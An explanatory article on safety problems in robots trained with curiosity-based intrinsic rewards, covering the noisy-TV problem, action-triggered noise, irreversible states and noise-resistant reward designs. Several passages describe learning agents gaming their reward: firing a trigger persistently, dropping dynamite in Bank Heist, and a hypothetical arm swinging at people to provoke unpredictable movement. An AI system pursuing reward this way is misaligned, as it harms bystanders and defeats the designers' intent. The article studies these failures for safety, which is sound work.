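# Safety problems in robots that learn through self-directed exploration

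## What does it mean for a robot to learn by exploring on its own?

Self-directed exploration is a way of training a robot either with no set task or with a task plus extra credit for finding things out. The robot acts, observes the result, and computes a score for how new, surprising or informative the result was. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation or artificial curiosity. "Curiosity" here refers to a formula and implies nothing about what a machine feels. Researchers usually build it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a learner tries actions and comes to prefer the ones that score higher.

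A robot arm might sit on a table with a wooden block, a steel cup, a coin and a bunch of keys within reach, and no instructions to stack or sort them. A camera points down at the objects, and the arm has to touch something next. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) put a real arm in much the same position in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. Their seven-jointed Sawyer arm learned to interact with objects from scratch, with no outside reward.

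In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the angles of the joints and the positions of the objects. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule the arm uses to choose its next action from what it observes. After each action the arm receives a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting arrangement to some end point. The scene then usually returns to the starting arrangement, which takes no effort in a simulator.

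The reward of a curious learner has two parts:

r = r_extrinsic + η · r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward is a score for doing a task set by the designer, and the intrinsic reward is a score the learner gives itself for new, surprising or informative experience. The weight η (eta) sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one, and Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow it to shrink as training goes on. The arm is an ordinary task learner when η is zero, and only curiosity drives it when there is no extrinsic reward. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares the two rewards to two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

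The extrinsic part of the reward can also be negative. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, gives the example of pain when a robot bumps into a wall. The extrinsic part can therefore penalize harm, but a robot that runs on intrinsic reward alone lacks this penalty.

### Prediction error and novelty

The older of the two basic intrinsic rewards needs a *dynamics model*, a learned predictor of what will follow from an action in a given state. Call the model f, the current state s, the action a, and the state that actually follows s′. The reward is the prediction error, the gap between forecast and outcome:

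r_intrinsic = ½ ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

The double bars stand for distance. Suppose the model predicts that a push will slide the block 2 cm and the block slides 5 cm. The error is 3 cm and the reward is 4.5. After some practice, the model predicts the push to within a centimetre, the reward drops to 0.5 or less, and the arm gets more reward by trying something else. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to images, but measured the error on learned features of the image instead of raw pixels, because pixels contain much that has nothing to do with the agent. The paper's example is leaves moving in a breeze, which no model will predict pixel by pixel and which do not matter to the agent.

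The other basic reward is the *novelty bonus*, which is high in rarely visited states and falls with repeated visits. It is calculated from visit counts and requires no forecast. If the learner has been in state s n times, the bonus can be 1/n or 1/√n, which falls more slowly. With 1/√n, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Counting works when there are few states. A camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice, so an arm that counted images would find everything new for ever. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, offered a substitute for counting that has become a standard tool. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, starts with random internal settings and never changes. It turns any image x into a list of numbers g(x), which mean nothing in particular. The second network, the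 predictor, learns to produce the same list, and it trains only on images the learner has already collected. The bonus is the amount by which the imitation fails:

r_intrinsic = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

where ĝ(x) is the predictor's output. A neural network does better on inputs that resemble its training data, so the imitation is good for familiar views and poor for strange ones. The size of the failure then serves as a rough inverse count.

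To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of a second digit. The error on new images of the second digit fell steadily as its share of the training data grew. Ordinary training also did not lead the predictor to copy the target perfectly on every possible input. A good enough predictor might do so, which would leave no bonus anywhere.

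Three further intrinsic rewards recur in the literature:

- *Learning progress* is the rate at which prediction error is falling, used in place of the error itself.
- *Information gain* is the amount by which an observation reduces the learner's uncertainty about how its world works.
- *Empowerment* is the degree of control that the learner's actions give it over what happens next.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

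Prediction error is useful as a reward only to the extent that a bad prediction means the robot has something to learn, which is often but not always the case.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more experience removes it. The arm has never lifted the steel cup, so its model forecasts the lift badly, but the forecasts become accurate after a few dozen lifts. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness, and no amount of experience removes it. If the arm flips the coin, its thousandth forecast of heads or tails is no better than its first. A single wrong forecast looks the same in both cases, and the prediction-error formula rewards both alike. The arm therefore earns reward from the cup for only an afternoon but can earn it from the coin indefinitely. The tendency of a learner rewarded for surprise to stay with a source of endless randomness is called the *noisy-TV problem*,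 after a thought experiment with a television showing static.

In practice, prediction error doesn't divide neatly into lack of data and randomness. Burda and colleagues list two other sources, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. The first of these can have the same practical effect as randomness, as it does with a bunch of keys. Pathak and colleagues, in the work with the Sawyer arm, point out that nothing about the keys is inherently random, yet the motion of each key is so hard to forecast that a curious robot could easily go on playing with the bunch and ignore everything else.

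*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that moves strangely on ice, where the cause may be the ground or worn motors. Walking more on the same ice will not necessarily show which it is. The uncertainty is epistemic because there is a fact to find out, but only the right kind of experience can remove it.

Caron and colleagues note that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the learner is solving. The policy that collects the most total reward may then differ from the policy that does the task best. Any such difference lasts as long as the intrinsic reward does, so it persists if the reward never fades. They conclude that a good intrinsic reward should track only epistemic uncertainty and fall to zero once the learner understands its surroundings.

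### Why designers want it, and where it came from

Designers usually reward a robot for being surprised because task rewards are often too rare to learn from. In one test by Pathak and colleagues, an agent in a maze of nine rooms received a reward of 1 for reaching a particular spot and zero for everything else. Even the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. An agent that moves at random may never reach the spot, and until it does, it gets no task reward to learn from. An intrinsic reward gives it a signal at every step.

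The second reason is that the skills may be useful later. The same team trained an agent on the first level of the game *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It crossed a good part of that level, then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch. Burda and colleagues found that an agent trained only on their novelty bonus regularly discovered more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which many earlier learners had scored little or nothing. Reusable skills are the more attractive prospect for robotics, because they suggest that a robot could practise on its own for a while and then learn individual jobs quickly.

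The idea is over thirty years old. By Schmidhuber's account, the first version, in 1990, rewarded a learner for its predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) instead rewarded the system for situations in which it had learned to expect to learn something, and tested this method in an artificial environment with some randomness. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the 1991 method cut learning time by a factor of about ten.

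From around 2000, the idea was taken up in developmental robotics, a field that tries to have robots acquire skills as infants do, cumulatively and without a fixed list of tasks. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, two of its central figures, also started by rewarding prediction error and later switched to rewarding improvement in prediction. Deep neural networks then made it possible to compute such rewards from camera images, and much of the research shifted to video games.

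Curiosity-driven learning has since returned to robots. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) continues the developmental line of research with an agent that receives vision, touch, a sense of its own joints and two channels of speech. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot hand's curiosity should focus mainly on uncertainty in its sense of touch. With no task reward, a simulated gripper learned to approach, grasp and lift objects. The researchers then trained a pick-and-place policy on the recorded data, with no further practice. When the curiosity bonus left out touch, the gripper rarely engaged with the object. All of this work was done in simulation, where a gripper that squeezes too hard causes no real damage.

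He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, argue that intrinsic rewards do not steer a robot towards the safe, object-centred contact that skilled handling requires. They consider safe behaviour easier to demonstrate than to write down, so they start instead from minutes of human play, which a robot hand learns to imitate and then continues on its own.

### What a body changes

Most of the successes so far have been in software. Burda and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 1.97 billion frames, on 128 copies of a game in parallel. A single robot taking 20 readings a second would need about three years without a break to collect that many readings. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) notes that physical behaviour cannot run faster than real time, and that the only way around this is to use more robots, which need more maintenance.

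A robot that learns by physical trial and error can need considerable maintenance. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot of about 1.2 kg to survive reinforcement learning. It learned to walk in about an hour of real experience. Its reward was simple forward progress, so the study didn't test curiosity, but it does show how a robot's body can wear and fail. During development the robot wore holes in its feet, and its walking ground fine dust out of the wooden floor, which changed the friction underfoot. In a stress test with a heavy load, a knee motor on the cheaper version shut down from heat after about half an hour. A leg broke during one of the learning runs, possibly because of a missing screw, and took less than ten minutes to replace. Lupu and colleagues also cut the opening phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about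 four minutes, partly because random actions can damage the robot. They generally dealt with these problems by fitting larger motors than the robot needed and shaping the legs so that they could not hit each other. They expect more complex robots to take substantially more effort.

When a robot's foot wears down or the floor gets dusty, its old predictions become wrong again. Under the formula above, which rewards surprise, the robot would earn new reward from these errors, even when its own deterioration caused them.

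A robot exploring on its own also needs a way to reset between attempts. A walking robot that falls over has to get up before it can learn more about walking. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained a real four-legged robot without task rewards, tried a scripted way of standing up and also a detector that paused training until a person had set the robot upright. The detector sometimes signalled too early that the robot was ready. Robot arms have a milder version of this problem. In *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026), a small home-built arm practised putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again. Putting the cube in worked when run alone but failed five times out of five in continuous practice, because each attempt began wherever the last had ended. Sending the arm back to a home position between attempts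 fixed this. In the first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, failed attempts still took up 242 of the 434 seconds of movement.

Exploration methods from video games can assume that the player can always restart. Burda and colleagues argue that a curious player should not treat "game over" as the end of all future reward, since the player only has to replay the opening. Their agents explored more rooms when they stopped treating it as final. This reasoning is right for a game, but on a robot the equivalent of "game over" may be a stripped gearbox, an *irreversible state* from which the learner cannot return to where it was. *Leave no Trace* (2017) addresses part of the problem by training a second policy to return to the start and by breaking off attempts that look unlikely to allow a return. Its experiments took place in simulation.

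Finally, a robot shares its space with things and people. The 2019 survey of behaviour learning points out that robots can break and can also damage other things. Because most useful behaviours involve contact, someone usually has to supervise, which places a person near a machine whose next move nobody has specified. Telrandhe and Sharma report two attempts that began while someone was still holding or releasing the cube. They discarded both as invalid data, which was reasonable for a small printed arm, but with an industrial arm somebody would have had to write an accident report, or at least a near-miss report.

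### Three kinds of failure

It helps to keep three failures apart, because they have different causes and call for different remedies.

One problem is wasted exploration. A robot arm might flip a coin or rattle keys all day and learn nothing more about the block or the cup. This happens when the intrinsic reward for an activity does not fade after the robot stops learning from it. The repetition may not break anything, but on a physical robot it still wears down the motors and takes up someone's attention.

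Another problem is attraction to damage, where the reward itself is higher when harm occurs. A glass that shatters is harder to predict than one that stays on the table, and a broken glass is a new sight. If no other term in the reward counts against breakage, a learner that works as designed has a reason to push the glass. Results from games hint at this. When Burda and colleagues plotted their novelty bonus over one episode, several of its spikes occurred when the player lost a life. A spike is not proof that an agent seeks the event out, and dying in a game has little consequence. But the formula does not distinguish harmless surprises from ruinous ones, and Schmidhuber openly set aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat" to get on with the theory.

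A robot can also cause harm by accident, without any such attraction. The arm reaches for the block, misjudges the distance and knocks the cup to the floor. Robots with an ordinary task reward have accidents like this too, as the Open Ant's broken leg suggests. They happen because the robot doesn't know what its actions will do. As *Leave no Trace* concedes, there is no accurate way to predict this early in learning, which is also when the robot tries the most unfamiliar things. A dynamics model good enough to predict the accident would have to be learned from experience the robot does not yet have.

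A single broken cup does not show whether the robot broke it by accident or because it was drawn to breakage, but a long record of its behavior might. Accidents should become rarer as the robot grows more skilled, whereas a robot drawn to breakage should get better at breaking cups with practice, at least until broken cups stop being surprising.

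## Why do curious learners get stuck watching noise?

When a robot is rewarded for prediction error, the reward from events it can learn to predict shrinks as it learns. Random events stay unpredictable, so they eventually give more reward than the learnable ones.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a flickering light and a drawer. The light reads 0 or 1 at random, each half the time, and the dynamics model has to predict the next reading. The reward is the squared error, without the factor of ½, which would only scale every reward alike. A model that always guesses 0 is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average error is 0.5. Training then moves the guess, g, to wherever the average is lowest:

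average error = ½ · g² + ½ · (1 − g)² = (g − ½)² + ¼

Suppose a light is on (1) or off (0) at random, with equal probability. The best guess is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 on every reading, so the squared error is 0.25 each time. For any guess g, the expected squared error is (g − ½)² + ¼. The first term is the epistemic part, which goes to zero with practice. The ¼ is the aleatoric part, which remains even after a million readings.

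The drawer holds the same things every time, so the model can learn it. Say that its error starts at 1 and halves with each visit:

| Visit | Reward from the drawer | Reward from the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

From the fourth visit on, the light gives a larger reward than the drawer. The drawer's rewards total at most 2, however often the robot opens it, while every eight looks at the light add another 2.

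A policy trained to collect the most reward will drift towards the light even when training works correctly. A second drawer across the room would give a reward of 1 on the first visit, which is more than the light gives. But the policy learns from rewards the robot has already received, and the robot has received rewards from the light and none from the drawer it has never opened.

Scoring the prediction error differently changes how much reward remains after learning, but doesn't eliminate it. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, it settles at the event's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the event is. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) points out that this happens even with infinite experience. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a die about 2.6 bits, so a learner with both in reach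 would end up rolling the die.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested agents on a grid of 900 squares, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns were fixed in one half of the grid and randomly redrawn on every visit in the other. An agent rewarded for prediction error started at the boundary and stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. After 35,000 steps, its model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable squares. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07 (the square root of 200 × 0.25), so the agent had learned essentially nothing about them. An agent that moved at random did much better, finishing with an error of 2.35, though the lack of walls made the grid easier to explore at random.

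### The maze with a television

For years the television was only a thought experiment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in a range of simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They did not see the problem in any of the games, so they built a simulated television to test for it.

Burda and colleagues put an agent in a virtual maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. An agent with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial. An agent that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent a new action that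 changed the channel at random.

The study as a whole compared four ways of describing an image to the dynamics model:

- *Raw pixels*, with nothing removed.
- *Random features*, the output of a neural network with random settings that never change.
- *Autoencoder features*, a compressed summary from which a second network can approximately rebuild the image.
- *Inverse-dynamics features*, which a network learns by looking at the images before and after an action and working out which action the agent took.

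Burda and colleagues tested only random features and inverse-dynamics features in the maze, because raw pixels had done badly in all the games and the autoencoder was somewhat unstable. With both, the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents that trained for long enough learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues do not explain why these agents succeeded. One likely reason is that the goal still gave a reward of 1, so an agent that stumbled on it had a reward that could compete with the television. An agent with no extrinsic reward would not have had that incentive.

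The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used a single maze with noise that the researchers had designed to be distracting, and later work has tested many more kinds. But it demonstrated the noisy-TV problem, which people had previously only argued would occur, and it showed that a filter many people had hoped would solve the problem did not.

### Why the remote control matters

The inverse-dynamics features served as the filter. Pathak and colleagues had proposed them in 2017 to represent what the agent controls and what it can't control but can be affected by, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The features should leave out everything else. Leaves moving in the breeze don't help the network work out whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and they earn no reward.

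The method worked for this kind of noise. In a maze similar to the later one, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had managed the same maze without the noise.

The remote control defeats the filter because the agent's own action now causes the noise. If the picture on the screen has changed, the agent probably pressed the button, so the screen is useful evidence about the action. In the simplest version, the network processes the two images separately and can detect a change only by comparing the results. The features therefore can't record only that a change took place, which would be easy to predict. They must hold enough of each picture to tell it from the next. The dynamics model has to predict those features but can't,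 because the next picture is random.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) names the two cases. *State noise* is already present in the environment, like a television left on. *Action-triggered noise* appears when the agent does something, like pressing a button on the remote. The paper measures the effect of action-triggered noise in a version of Mountain Car, a standard test in which a small car has to rock its way out of a valley. The agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features explored 91% of the possible positions and speeds without this control, but 13% with it. The freeze itself causes some of this loss, since a frozen car explores nothing. But six other methods were tested with the same control, and none lost more than 64% of its coverage, compared with 86% for the inverse-dynamics method.

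Curious learners can get stuck this way even when nobody has added a television to the environment. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find their way through simulated mazes, using a simulator whose controls included a trigger. Although there was no reason to shoot at anything, the agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to fire persistently because firing produced images that earned curiosity rewards.

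State noise can also do harm, and how it does so depends on where it appears. Jarrett and colleagues tested this in a small maze with four movable blocks along the route, using an agent driven only by a recent form of prediction error. Without noise, the agent got past all four blocks. When the blocks drifted at random, it rarely got beyond the second, because watching them was rewarding enough. In another version, random pixels covered a quarter of every frame, regardless of where the agent was or what it did. This noise gave the same reward everywhere, so it could not attract the agent to any particular place. The agent still did even worse, because the reward from the pixels obscured the much smaller reward from finding something new. When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, it started doing nothing almost at once and continued to do so.

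The same study also found the problem in *Bank Heist*, an ordinary video game. The player cannot predict where a robbed bank will reappear, and random events like this, which were already part of the game, disrupted the prediction-error agent. The good results in games in 2018 may therefore be due as much to the predictability of most old video games as to curiosity.

### Things that only look random

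An event can trap a learner without being truly random, as with the bunch of keys. Burda and colleagues make the same point about events whose causes the agent cannot observe.

The flickering light can keep producing reward even if it isn't random. Suppose somebody in the next room switches it on and off according to a printed schedule. A model with access to the schedule would predict every reading and receive no reward. The robot can't see through the wall, so for its model the light is on half the time and off half the time, the best prediction is 0.5, and the reward stays at 0.25. A model too simple to represent the schedule would do no better even with access to it.

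In principle, a robot could learn to reduce this error with a better sensor or a larger model, but the reward only encourages more visits to the light, which will not help. This matters more for robots than for game-playing agents. A game has a modest set of rules, most of them visible on the screen, whereas a robot's surroundings are full of friction, slack cables and people with their own plans. Much of what a robot cannot predict probably comes from the limits of its sensors or model, and very little of it is truly random.

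### What the noise would be on a robot

In their work with the Sawyer arm, Pathak and colleagues say randomness can enter through the robot's observations, the way its motors carry out a command, and the result of that command, as when a robot flips a coin. The evidence is uneven across the three, and most of it comes from experiments in software.

The most direct evidence concerns noise from the robot's own jerky motion. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms to move in ways that would improve their vision. When raw prediction error was part of the reward, the arm made larger and less smooth movements, because larger actions change the image more and make it harder to predict. The effect could be strong. For example, if a model misjudges every push by 10%, its error is 0.2 cm for a 2 cm push and 1 cm for a 10 cm push. If the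 reward is the squared error, the longer push earns 25 times as much, although the robot may learn no more from it.

The evidence for jerkiness comes from comparing example runs, not from measuring many runs. The arm was also not stuck, since adding raw prediction error to the reward still cut the vision model's error by 6.8% compared with rewarding visual novelty alone. The learner was biased towards violent movement but otherwise making progress, and on a real arm that bias might be harder to notice than a complete standstill.

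The mazes with random pixels support the idea that sensor noise can distract a curious learner, but those pixels were far cruder than the grain in a camera image. It is therefore an inference that noise from a real camera or touch sensor would distract a robot in the same way. It is also an inference that moving people would distract one, since the nearest experiment used drifting blocks. Pathak and colleagues name shadows and other agents as likely distractions but did not test either.

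Jarrett and colleagues modified *Montezuma's Revenge* so that, on about one step in ten, the game ignored the player's command and repeated the previous one. An agent running on prediction error alone immediately stopped making progress. A gripper that loses its hold on objects one time in ten presents a similar problem, but that too is an inference.

The concern about reflections rests on reasoning alone. A steel cup on the table throws highlights that shift whenever the arm nudges it, and a model that does not know the cup's shape or the lamps' positions will predict those highlights badly. Because the arm's own actions cause the shifts, the inverse-dynamics filter probably would not help.

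One result from a physical robot is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. After training with prediction-error curiosity, the Sawyer arm touched an unfamiliar object in only 1% of its actions, compared with 17% for random movement. But Pathak and colleagues were comparing training methods as well as rewards, and they trained the curious policy with a slow method that may have failed for reasons unrelated to noise.

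### When distraction is dangerous

None of these experiments recorded an injury or a broken machine, so what follows is inference. A robot that stands still and watches a lamp wastes electricity and someone's time, and a simulated robot wastes even less. State noise that the robot can observe from a distance will usually be harmless in this way, and an operator who checks after an hour will see what has happened.

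Noise that the robot triggers itself is more worrying, because the robot has to keep repeating an action to get it. The risk depends on the action. Pressing a button ten thousand times wears out the button, while shaking a bunch of keys that many times may eventually send them across the room. If the results of a harder shake are also less predictable, the robot gets more reward for shaking harder.

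People are the worst case. A person near the robot moves in ways its model cannot predict, so the formula already rewards watching them. If the person also flinches or steps back when the arm swings towards them, the robot can cause more unpredictable movement by swinging, and the formula would reward it for swinging again. This would happen even if the formula did not reward damage itself.

Filtering out noise can create another risk. Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. In a warehouse, these could include forklifts. If the features leave out forklifts, the robot gets no curiosity reward for learning how they move, and its model of them may stay poor.

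Even the harmless kind of distraction can cause trouble later if somebody uses the dynamics model to decide which actions are safe. After 35,000 steps, the model learned by the agent on the grid was still no better than guesswork on half the squares. An engineer who judged a robot's model by its hours of practice could easily trust its predictions about a drawer the robot had hardly opened.

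## Which measures of curiosity resist noise, and at what cost?

A curiosity reward that resists noise should depend only on the part of the prediction error that practice can remove, but the robot observes only the total error. Each method of resisting noise therefore uses additional information, such as the model's earlier errors, other models' predictions, an estimate of the noise, or the outcome itself.

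### Learning progress

The oldest repair rewards the fall in prediction error:

r_intrinsic = error before learning − error after learning

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes rewarding learning progress as the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem, and credits it to Schmidhuber and to Kaplan and Oudeyer. The robot is rewarded for how much its prediction error falls after learning. This reward should ignore noise, because the error due to noise is the same before and after learning.

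The light and the drawer show how this works. The drawer's error again starts at 1 and halves with each visit. This time the light's model also starts out untrained and guesses 0, so its average error is 0.5, of which half is epistemic and half aleatoric. Say that the epistemic part halves with each look:

| Visit | Drawer: error | Drawer: reward | Light: average error | Light: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
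| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.266 | 0.008 |

The light's error never drops below 0.25, but its reward goes to zero. However long the robot looks at the light, it gets a total reward of at most 0.25, compared with 1 from the drawer.

The table uses averages, which a real robot has to estimate from single readings. Suppose the robot's model of the light has improved to the point where it predicts 0.4. Its squared error is 0.16 when the light is off and 0.36 when it is on. A robot that compared one reading with the next could record a gain of 0.2 even though its model had not changed. These false gains and losses cancel out in the long run, but 0.2 is more than six times the real progress on the fifth visit to the drawer.

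Hou and colleagues tackle this with a method called learning progress monitoring, which adds a second network. The second network learns to predict how large the error of the previous version of the dynamics model would have been in the same situation. The reward is

r_intrinsic = (predicted log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

The prediction averages out luck in the first term, but the second term still comes from a single observation. The logarithm makes the method reward proportional improvement. A robot would earn log 2, about 0.69, on each visit to a drawer for as long as its error there kept halving. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from step to step, the reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two reach zero together.

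A common test uses pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 is always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning progress monitoring brought the reward for both kinds of pair to zero after about 150 training steps. In a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit, the method reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. No rival reached as many under either condition. In the maze without noise, a different method did slightly better.

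The main weakness of rewarding learning progress is that it gives the robot no reason to persist with skills that take a long time to start improving. If a second drawer has a stiff latch, the robot's forecasts might not improve for the first fifty attempts. Its learning progress would then be zero, as it is for the light, and the robot would have no incentive to make a fifty-first attempt. A longer comparison period would help with the latch but would delay the reward for everything else.

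### Disagreement between models

Another repair trains several dynamics models on the same experience, each from a different random starting point, and rewards the spread of their forecasts:

r_intrinsic = variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, f_M(s, a)

Pathak and colleagues rewarded a Sawyer arm for disagreement among its predictive models. The models' predictions should differ where data are scarce and converge as data accumulate. For a random event, they all converge on the same average, so the disagreement disappears even though every prediction is still wrong.

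Two models are enough to show this. If one first predicts 0 for the light and the other predicts 1, the variance of their predictions is 0.25. As both predictions move towards 0.5, the variance falls to 0.125, then 0.063, and eventually to zero. The light's own aleatoric variance, also 0.25, doesn't enter the calculation because the formula compares the predictions only with each other, not with the actual reading. For the drawer, if the true value is 0 and the models start at +1 and −1, their squared errors are both 1 and so is the variance. If the squared errors halve with each visit, the variance does too, and the reward for the drawer is 1, 0.5, 0.25, the same as under plain prediction error.

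In the same example, disagreement would have failed as a measure if both models had started at +1. They would have agreed from the outset, so the drawer would have produced no reward even though both forecasts were wrong by 1. Jarrett and colleagues note that the models in an ensemble often converge too early on the same outputs, and that large ensembles are hard to train.

*Information gain* puts the idea on firmer theoretical ground. The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible settings of its dynamics model, θ, and updates it after every observation. The reward is the resulting fall in entropy, H:

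r_intrinsic = H[θ before seeing s′] − H[θ after seeing s′]

Caron and colleagues prove that this reward fades to zero as data accumulate, provided that the truth is among the possibilities the robot started with and can be distinguished from the others using data. For one standard type of model, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of inputs and α a measure of how smooth the dynamics are. With seven motor commands and one state variable, d is 8. If α is 2, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. They add that this rate assumes passively collected data, and that a learner that chooses its data well may improve on it.

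Updating a full distribution over the settings of a large neural network after every step is expensive, and the robot can calculate the gain only after it has acted. The usual substitute is the expected gain:

expected gain = H[average forecast] − average of H[each forecast]

Suppose two models each give the light a 50% chance of being on. The average forecast and each separate forecast all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose one model gives the light a 100% chance of being on and the other gives it a 0% chance. The average forecast is still 50%, but each separate forecast has an entropy of zero, so the expected gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Caron and colleagues show that for an ensemble this quantity measures disagreement. The approximation therefore has the weakness described above, since models that are wrong in the same way produce no expected gain.

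Even exact information gain does not always select the best explorer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that a plain running total of information gain favours the more informative policy when there are finitely many ways the world could be. But it also identifies information-gain objectives whose best-scoring policy learns strictly less than another policy.

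Tests of ensembles have given mixed results. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated maze, where each carried a television it could watch at any time. Each look produced a new image of white noise. An agent with no curiosity scored about 0.85, and the agent rewarded for disagreement among its models did worse. In principle, the models should have come to agree about the noise after enough viewing, but the agent was losing time in the maze in the meantime.

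### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single dynamics model with two outputs. One is the usual forecast. The other, σ̂², is an estimate of how much the outcome will vary at random around that forecast. The reward is the error minus the estimated noise:

r_intrinsic = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² − η · σ̂²

averaged over the numbers that make up the state. Here η sets how much of the noise to subtract, and is separate from the η that weights intrinsic reward. Nobody has to tell the model which events are random, because it learns σ̂² by minimizing

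loss = error / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

A high noise estimate shrinks the first term but raises the second, and the total is lowest when σ̂² equals the average error. The average error for the light is 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The same calculation creates a weakness. The loss is lowest when σ̂² matches the average error, whatever causes that error. If the forecasts for the drawer with the stiff latch are off by 1 for long enough, the noise estimate for that drawer will also approach 1, and its reward will vanish. A learnable event therefore earns a reward only until the noise estimate reaches the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate learnable error from noise cleanly.

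In their own tests, they put agents in four or six simulated rooms and gave them an action that scrambled about half of the next observation. The scrambling greatly reduced the number of places that a prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected the agent with subtraction. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, subtraction beat every method they compared it with when agents had a button that replaced the screen with random photographs, but without the button it did worse than random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity.

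In *Bank Heist*, an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity went in and out of the maze endlessly, which moved the banks unpredictably each time, and dropped dynamite as it went. This happened to earn a high score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the player's car. Adding noise subtraction made the agent explore more of the maze but score fewer points, so a good score in this game is poor evidence of exploration.

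The noise estimate also comes from a neural network, which may be badly wrong about situations unlike its training data. Overestimating the noise makes the robot overlook something worth learning, while underestimating it makes the robot treat noise as interesting. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the rewards may become less reliable the further an agent travels into new territory, and exploring robots are meant to enter such territory. These errors matter more if engineers use the same kind of estimate to decide which actions are safe.

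### Prediction in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start from a bet on a die. A player who bets on 6 and loses could not have predicted the loss, but it makes sense afterwards, because the die must have landed on a number from 1 to 5. A player who did not know the rules would find the result puzzling even after seeing the die. On this view, the useful measure of understanding is how well a model can explain an outcome once it has the random part.

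Their method therefore adds a network that looks at the outcome and produces a code, z, meant to hold whatever was unpredictable about it. The dynamics model then receives z along with the state and the action:

r_intrinsic = (1/λ) · ‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + leakage

where λ is a fixed weight. The leakage term measures how much z depends on the state and action. Without it, z could simply be a copy of the outcome. The error would then always be zero, and the robot would have no reason to explore anything.

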